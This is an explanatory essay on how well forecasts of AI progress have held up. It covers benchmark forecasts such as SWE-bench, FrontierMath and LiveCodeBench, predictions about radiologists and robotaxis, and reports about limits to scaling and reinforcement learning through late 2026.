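The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI to the public, asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results. Two of the starting scores in the table had already risen a great deal with OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers.

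| Benchmark | Best score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; expert = 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

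The forecasts were still too low on Cybench, by 20 points, and on OSWorld, by about 13. But they were close on two other benchmarks and too high on one, a much better result than in the 2021 contest. The AI Futures Project, one of the survey's partners, likewise judges in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks.

According to Epoch AI, some forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench because they expected the benchmark to be hard and didn't extrapolate from its scores. Others expected companies to withhold results suggesting that their models could help hackers. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters reasoned that companies were working hard on the benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly to near the maximum once they start climbing.

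Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held SWE-bench scores down, but a later audit by OpenAI suggests that they did. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, were therefore faulty, so a system could hardly score above about 84% without having seen the answers. The forecast of 88% may have been too high mainly because of these faulty tests.

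The AI Digest respondents were unusual in that half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and most had worked in AI for only a few years. They had recently seen o3's results and were forecasting just one year ahead. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to predict higher scores, but they were no more accurate than the rest.

A broader panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has done worse. The Forecasting Research Institute has used it since June 2025 to regularly survey leading computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the round that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by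 the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly 7 points. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, but they had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, a smaller advance than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests. This is a fair criticism of the score as a measure of progress, but a weaker defence of the forecasters, who were asked about that score and expected it to take five years to reach a level it reached in weeks.

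### FrontierMath

LEAP also asked about FrontierMath, a collection of original problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest, which are in Tier 4, take several days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the median expert expected a score of 75% on Tiers 1–3 by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more, which the researchers counted as saturation.

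Epoch AI looked slightly further ahead than the best score on FrontierMath by counting the problems that any model had solved at least once, since a later model may solve them reliably. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had together solved 57% of the problems when the best single run scored 29%. By the end of 2025 the best score had risen to 40.7%, still well below 57%.

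Scores on Tier 4 then rose much faster. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 problems are harder than those in Tiers 1–3, so a forecast of 75% on the easier tiers by 2030 now looks far too low.

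The two Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable, because the 5% was on the original 50 problems and the 97.6% was on a revised set of 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If some of these errors were wrong answers in the answer key, they would have lowered earlier scores, and correcting them would account for part of the rise. But errors can't explain most of it, since a model that could solve every sound problem would have scored far more than 5% in 2025.

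### Why the forecasts were low

Forecasters had little data to extrapolate from, and many assumed that a rate of progress that was about to change would continue. In 2021 MATH had only a handful of published results, all of them poor. A forecast of 12.7% was nearly double a score of 6.9%, which implied that the odds of a correct answer would rise about twofold, but they rose about 14-fold.

Forecasters could have learned from earlier benchmarks that scores on MATH might rise quickly. A reader of Steinhardt's first review gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test whose best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. Scores on new tests often improve quickly once researchers start working on them, because the first results come from models that nobody has adapted to the task.

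Changes in method contributed more to the forecast error than the wrong slope did. Minerva was trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, and it wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering (chain of thought). It also answered each problem many times and took the most common answer. This voting can raise a score without any further training. If a model gets a problem right on 30% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are scattered among many values, the right answer is still the most common one. A scaling law that relates loss to the size of a pretraining run includes none of these gains.

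Steinhardt published his reasoning with his 2022 forecast, listing several possible improvements on MATH and estimating what each might add. The actual gain over the next year was about 18 points, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had further trained on mathematics. He attributed about 8 of those points to training the model on correct step-by-step solutions and much of the rest to a larger and better-trained model. He had considered improvements to chain of thought, but mainly as better ways of prompting a finished model. He had also forgotten that larger models usually train on more text. On MMLU, the gains came almost entirely from scale, as he had predicted.

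The last error was overconfidence. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be, which Lifland complained about, but he thought that even without the limit, 50.3% on MATH would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, close to the 80% forecast by the tournament's AI experts, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. In 2023 Metaculus put the chance of a score above 95% at about 15% and above 97.5% at 7%, so by its estimates Steinhardt's wider range roughly halved the risk of a score above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt attributed his wider range to practice, because most new forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

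### What a high score is worth

A sceptic can accept that these forecasts were too low and still deny that this is strong evidence about general ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report first drafted mostly by language models, found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Scores rise faster than the abilities a test is meant to measure when its questions leak into training data or developers aim their work at it.

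Epoch AI raised a similar doubt about the AI Digest results. RE-Bench contains tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so a high score doesn't mean a model can do the job. The survey's other questions give mixed evidence. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. Customers were evidently paying for something the benchmarks had not fully captured. But forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technological change as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

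The Olympiad result is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score. The organisers write new problems for human contestants every year, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Both groups in the 2022 tournament also considered it the least likely outcome. Still, the Olympiad tests solving well-defined problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announces a further benchmark of open problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. These problems are closer to research, and their answers cannot leak because no one knows them.

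Comparisons with people can be unreliable too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes what the test's market questions measure. These questions show forecasters the current price in a prediction market. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. A program that repeated the price would have outscored most of them with no forecasting skill.

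### Which questions people asked

The record may also make forecasters look worse than they are, because AI forecasting contests mostly use benchmarks that models do badly on and researchers are about to work on. The bias is less clear when the questions are more varied. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of 69 questions with known outcomes that it had commissioned from Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they had overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers, and slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction.

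That result doesn't show that the benchmark forecasts were sound, because some of the other questions had little to do with AI progress. One set asked about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others asked about the number of papers in a six-month period, which may depend mainly on conference dates. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The analysis does show that forecasters are not generally too cautious about AI. When their forecasts were too high, the outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, so they were overconfident in both directions.

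The contests also overlap, since MATH and MMLU appeared in both Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament, and some people took part in both. A few events, mainly Minerva and GPT-4, therefore account for several of the recorded misses. Progress on Steinhardt's robustness test was slower than forecast, but that test appeared in only one of these contests.

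## Radiology and self-driving cars: forecasts that were too high

Unlike forecasts about the third link in the argument, some forecasts about the fourth, from abilities to useful work, were too high. In the years when most people were underestimating benchmark scores, some prominent researchers and executives announced that machines would soon take over whole jobs, including reading medical scans and driving. Neural networks made fast progress on the central task in both jobs, but they did not take over either job as soon as forecast.

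### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, told an audience that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. A 2024 New Republic article by a radiology resident quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He said it might take ten, but thought there were already plenty of radiologists.

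The first benchmark results seemed to support his forecast. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. The model was free and could run on a single consumer graphics processor.

The longer of Hinton's two deadlines passed in 2026, with radiologists in short supply. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever, according to A Learning Day's *AI isn’t replacing radiologists* (2025), which reproduces figures from Mousa's article. Mousa put average pay in 2025 at $520,000, while *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives $571,000. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had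 about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Over the same period, its radiology department began using more than 250 AI models.

AI may have saved labour despite the shortage, which might have been worse without it. But the shortage does show the harm that following the advice would have done. Training as a radiologist takes five years after medical school, often followed by another one or two to specialise further. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees after the speech, the first missing group would have been due to qualify in about 2022, just before the shortage that the resident described.

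Hinton has revised the forecast twice. In 2023 he expected deep learning to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports his new prediction that a radiologist and AI together will interpret most medical images, faster and more accurately than before. This is a reasonable forecast, but it undercuts his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, because a machine that only analyses images would justify that advice only if radiologists did little else.

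### How much of the job is reading images

Radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images, according to Mousa's figures as summarized in Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*. They spend most of the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administrative work. If AI saves a share s of the reading time and nothing else changes, each radiologist can handle 1/(1 − 0.36s) times as many cases. Halving the reading time raises output by 22%. Even software that read every image instantly and perfectly would raise it by only 56%, and if demand for scans also rose by 56%, a hospital would still need the same number of radiologists.

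The software also does less in a hospital than its benchmark scores suggest. Models learn from scans of particular patients on particular machines, and Mousa found that their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a different hospital. Most models also answer only one narrow question. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 models for radiology, but only 48% of radiologists used any AI.

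At the Mayo Clinic, AI models measure kidney volume, a slow job that staff once did by hand, and flag possible blood clots and tumours for a doctor to check. The head of the radiology department described AI as a second pair of eyes.

Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast screening. In Sweden two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard method or to one in which software rated each image for risk and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The software cut the number of readings by 44%, according to results published in 2025. Radiologists using it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

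That greatly reduced one part of the work, but a person still looked at every image. A Lithuanian company has had European approval since 2022 for a program that goes further, reporting on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

By 2026, AI could do some of the reading better than the usual two doctors, and a little of it alone. But handing over the easy scans may cause problems later. The resident in The New Republic pointed out that trainees learn to read difficult scans by first reading thousands of easy ones, and that inexperienced radiologists are more likely than experienced ones to accept a wrong answer from the software.

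### What companies promised about cars

Self-driving cars also looked close to ready when companies began promising them. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a laboratory at MIT and founded several robot companies, recalls in *My Early Experience with Self Driving Cars* that he rode on public roads in one of Google's self-driving cars in April 2012. Over the next few years, executives gave dates for when such cars would be ready.

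| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 |
| Daimler's chairman, 2014 | Fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025 | His successor announced a "reality check" in 2019 |
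| Tesla's Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals would carry paying passengers by 2021 | Argo AI, the self-driving company that Ford had funded, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft's John Zimmer, 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |

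Brooks collected 20 forecasts about self-driving cars in March 2017 and has tracked them since. By the end of 2025, 18 had reached their dates. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), none of them had come true, either on time or late. Brooks uses a strict definition of self-driving that excludes cars people help remotely.

People kept making new promises after earlier forecasts failed. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) recalls that he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every Tesla robotaxi in service at the end of 2020. Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025, with a safety monitor in every car.

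### Why the early progress misled people

Most driving is routine, so a system can quickly learn to handle nearly all of it and still be far from ready. Labelling 99% of photographs correctly is a very good benchmark result, but a taxi with the same success rate at junctions could make a mistake every day. The remaining situations are numerous and unusual, and each is too rare to appear often in the training data. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. His team had been aiming for freeways since 2009 and first carried the public on them in November 2025.

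Regulators can halt a robotaxi service after a single bad case, whatever its average record, as happened to General Motors' company Cruise. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and pushed her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A spokesperson called it an "extremely rare event". California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said Cruise had at first shown them only part of the video (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns*, 2023). Cruise denied this. General Motors shut the service down for good in December 2024.

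Rare events can also affect a whole fleet at once. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm first. So many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. A company that hires only enough people for an average day will have too few during such an event.

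Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks points out that an ordinary taxi doesn't need this service because the driver is there. Taxi driving, like radiology, includes small duties that measurements of the main task left out.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

The size of the safety problem explains much of the delay. Suppose that deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). A clean record is convincing, at the usual 95% level, if a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives

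n = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

Traffic crashes kill about 1.2 people for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than eleven years to cover that distance. If the fleet causes one death, the requirement rises to about 395 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 525 million. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing that it is safer would take roughly 5 billion miles.

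By the same formula, a prototype that drives 1,000 miles without help has shown only that it needs help less than about once every 330 miles. Such a demonstration, though impressive, therefore falls more than five orders of magnitude short of the evidence needed.

Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles with no one at the wheel by September 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). A fleet with the average human death rate would have about a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. The comparison is also rough, because Waymo drives mostly on city streets in mild climates and has changed its software many times.

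Companies can show more about less serious crashes because these are more common. If human drivers have some kind of crash once every million miles, 3 million miles without one are enough to show that a company's cars crash less often. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's own claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Billy Riggs, an outside researcher at the University of San Francisco, also says the data show that autonomous vehicles are safer than people, though he adds that the cars often fail to understand context (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

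### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Context was the problem again in November 2026, when three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway and, the next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, and the fault would not have shown up in the company's crash statistics. The state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. It had already paused them that year, from May to late July, because of construction zones.

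City service continued and is now large. Waymo operates in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter, and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go completed 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, or about 250,000 a week, according to a company statement (Baidu, 2026). By October it had reached 30 cities, though it was only testing in some of them.

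Tesla's service is smaller but growing. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reports that in August observers found Tesla's cars in Austin, Texas, carrying passengers without monitors, which Musk had promised by the end of 2025. In September the company opened public rides there in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, about five years after the 2021 date Ford had promised for such a service. Tesla is much further from the million robotaxis. It had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas in mid-November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), and registered cars aren't necessarily carrying riders.

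The driverless cars that forecasters predicted from 2012 to 2017 were therefore possible. Brin's promise came true about three years late in one suburban area, and by the mid-2020s people in several large cities could hail a car with no driver. Other promises failed outright. Lyft's required self-driving cars to take over most of a national business, but ten years later they have not done so.

The main remaining uncertainty is cost. Alphabet, Waymo's parent, reports Waymo's results in a segment called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The segment therefore spent about $6.50 for each dollar of revenue. Some of the loss comes from other projects, but the segment's revenue grew by only 8% in a year while its loss grew by 43%.

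Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to report that Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. The cars had no passenger for almost 48% of the miles. A pause in freeway service and a growing fleet may explain much of this, and September was a record month for rides.

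### A sceptic's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, AI and space travel, because he thought the public was expecting too much too soon. He promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most of them take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table lists six relevant ones.

| Prediction in 2018 | Date | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | Waymo is in 15 metropolitan areas |
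| Driverless taxis in a major city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere | not before 2032 | Waymo offered something close in San Francisco by 2024 |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | between 2027 and 2031 | No city has plans to |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks | not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
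| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, by Brooks's own grading |

Readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic, but he now says he was a little too optimistic overall. On cars, his cautious forecasts were far more accurate than the executives'. He expected the first limited service in a major city no earlier than 2021 or 2022 (his scorecards give different years), while several companies had promised far more by then.

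Brooks's scoring method makes his record look better than it is, however. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" 2028 is wrong only if it happens before 2028, so a forecaster who named distant years for everything would seldom be wrong. Brooks admits that Waymo's San Francisco service looks like the one he expected no earlier than 2032, and it arrived eight years before that date. He does not count this as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and a human driver is still better at choosing where to stop.

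The objection about remote staff was fair when companies were promising cars that needed no help, but it has weakened as data have become available. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed a human gave instructions every few miles. Hubbard reports that California's third-quarter data show 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a Waymo car over 33.3 million miles, or about one every 206 miles. The count may leave out help given while a car was moving.

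Brooks also underestimated how quickly Waymo would spread. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in the summer of 2026, he relaxed his definition to allow remote helpers and declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not grow fivefold in 2027. By November, Waymo was in 15 areas. It would still have to more than triple that number in a year to prove him wrong, so he will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

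His forecasts about AI itself were worse. It is generous to count language models as the advance beyond deep learning that he predicted, because they are deep neural networks. In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, he wrote that the results of all the computing since 2012 were not very impressive compared with what a person learns in the same time, and that he was worried about what would happen when the deep learning bubble burst. Four years later he warned that another AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest, might be just around the corner (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). Spending on AI has since grown several times over. He was much better at judging machines that had to work reliably in the physical world than at judging how far software alone could go.

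### From a score to a job

Hinton and the car executives each saw a system do well at the most easily measured part of a job and concluded that the job would soon be gone. They were wrong for different reasons. Reading images is about a third of a radiologist's work, so even perfect software would leave most of the job in place. Driving is nearly all of a taxi driver's work, but a system has to do it almost without error, including in conditions unlike any in its training data.

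Some people now make similar claims about office work. The Decoder makes this comparison, citing statements by OpenAI's Sam Altman and others that AI will soon replace entire professions, and argues that these statements confuse automating tasks with eliminating jobs. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, face both difficulties because they must complete many steps without a serious mistake and because much of a job lies outside the tasks that benchmarks contain.

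But the optimists have a stronger case for some office work than for driving, because mistakes can be caught and discarded. A programmer can test an agent's code and throw it away if it fails, losing a few minutes, whereas a car's mistake at a junction can't be undone. A system that is right nine times in ten can therefore be useful for work that is easy to check. Even Brooks, who distrusts language models, wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants had made real progress, which he credited to the controls that companies build around them. He considered coding a narrow but high-impact use.

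Firms are buying AI much faster than cities adopted robotaxis. Revenue at Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to businesses, more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the same quarter that revenue at Alphabet's Other Bets, which includes Waymo, grew by 8%. Baidu's revenue from outside customers who pay to use the models on its platform rose more than twelvefold in a year, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Baidu also reported that its industrial AI agent had customers in 25 of China's 41 main branches of industry. Both companies are reporting their own sales, Baidu's growth starts from an undisclosed base, and cloud revenue includes plenty of ordinary computing. Still, spending on this scale means that many firms find the tools useful for something, which was much less true of robotaxis at a similar stage.

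Purchases of AI tools are a poor measure of whether the tools replace workers. The Mayo Clinic bought or built 250 models and still hired 140 more radiologists. A better measure is how much human attention each unit of finished work still needs. The Swedish trial needed 44% fewer readings for the same number of women. For Waymo in California, Hubbard found that remote staff helped at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, so the need for help grew in step with the driving. Few firms that use AI agents publish a comparable figure, such as the hours employees spend checking and correcting an agent's work. Without such figures, rising sales could mean that agents are taking over jobs or that, like the software in radiology, they are making the people in those jobs more productive.

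## Reports that scaling had ended, and what followed

Since 2018, sceptics of scaling have announced several times that gains from larger networks were ending or soon would. In late 2024, reporters with sources inside the leading companies made this claim. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that allow a fairly detailed check of what those reporters had heard.

### Two early warnings

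Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who taught at New York University, opened *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) with a section titled "Is deep learning approaching a wall?" He listed ten weaknesses, beginning with the amount of data the method needs, and concluded that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general intelligence. His warning that gains might soon stop held up poorly, as GPT-2 appeared a year later and GPT-3 a year after that. Neither model tested his more cautious conclusion about general intelligence.

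In March 2022 Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay in the magazine Nautilus, that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3 had stopped improving on some measures, such as toxicity and truthfulness. He was right about toxicity, on which Chinchilla did no better than Gopher. But a year later GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, where the best score in mid-2022 had been about 68%. Marcus had also objected that the measures which improve with scale do not capture comprehension, and a higher score on one of them cannot refute this objection.

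### The reports of late 2024

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 newsletter article, summarizes the press reports. The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI had trained as the successor to GPT-4, beat earlier models by a far smaller margin than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its new family. Anthropic's website had promised that model "later this year", but the company then removed the phrase.

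Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he said at NeurIPS, the field's main annual conference, that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end", because there is only one internet to learn from. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already posted "there is no wall" in response to the reports.

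The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different account of the missing models. It wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and scaled as expected, but that Anthropic preferred to use it internally, to generate synthetic training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and help judge its answers. This made sense because a company has little reason to sell a large model if it can transfer most of that model's abilities to a smaller, cheaper one. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous large model, Claude 3 Opus, and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it said was better on a number of benchmarks.

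Both accounts fit what the public could see, which was a year of better small models and no new large ones.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and most observers found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, as believing that OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

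GPT-5 came out that summer. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and if GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pretraining would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

The step back reflected a limited supply of chips, according to You. SemiAnalysis had put GPT-4's training run at about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so a run 100 times larger would need 25,000 × 100 / 3, or more than 800,000 H100s, for the same three months. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's compute, would have occupied around half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Increasing training compute a hundredfold every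 two years requires a company's computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which You called unrealistic. A hundredfold increase over three years still requires about fivefold growth a year.

If this is right, GPT-5 is weak evidence of how much a larger pretraining run would have achieved, because OpenAI did not try one. xAI's Grok 4 is better evidence. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, who had forecast a compute slowdown, thought xAI had tried to "brute force" a result without the algorithmic improvements its rivals had made.

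Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, said pretraining was not dead. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect a new training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

### Reinforcement learning takes over

Meanwhile, companies had found a more efficient way to turn compute into performance. A base model has only been pretrained to predict text. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check and have it write many long attempts at each. They then adjust its weights to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first well-known model built this way.

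Developers can then use more compute to run more reinforcement learning or to let the finished model write more reasoning before it answers. The second option increases the cost of every answer. OpenAI did both for o3. When it released the model in April 2025, it claimed that large-scale reinforcement learning follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that another tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning had still brought clear gains.

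Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration in benchmark results to the months when companies began to use more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and long written reasoning. Because these changes came together, the timing does not reveal which mattered most. One of the four measures, based on WeirdML V2, did not speed up. That test allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such tight limits. If so, the gains were partly specific to the conditions that developers trained for.

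Toby Ord accepted OpenAI's trend but thought it required very large increases in compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared the slopes on OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 and found that the same improvement took about twice as many orders of magnitude of extra reinforcement learning as of extra reasoning. Other researchers had estimated that a 1,000-fold increase in reasoning improves a model about as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining, the usual step between GPT generations. Three orders of magnitude of reasoning correspond to six of reinforcement learning, so he concluded that matching one GPT-sized step would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

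The early gains were affordable because spending on reinforcement learning started so low. If a developer spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, raising that amount tenfold adds 9% to the combined cost. A second tenfold increase adds 82%, and a third makes the total 5.5 times as large. In 2025, Epoch AI's researchers judged that compute for training after pretraining could not keep growing at the rate at the time for much more than a year.

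OpenAI and Ord therefore agreed on the shape of the curve but disagreed about whether it was good news, as optimists and pessimists had done with the original scaling laws.

### The figures OpenAI and Anthropic published

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in a post on OpenAI's website titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies normally keep such figures secret. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

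Log-perplexity, the measure he used, is another name for the loss. OpenAI calculates it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-4's value of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%.

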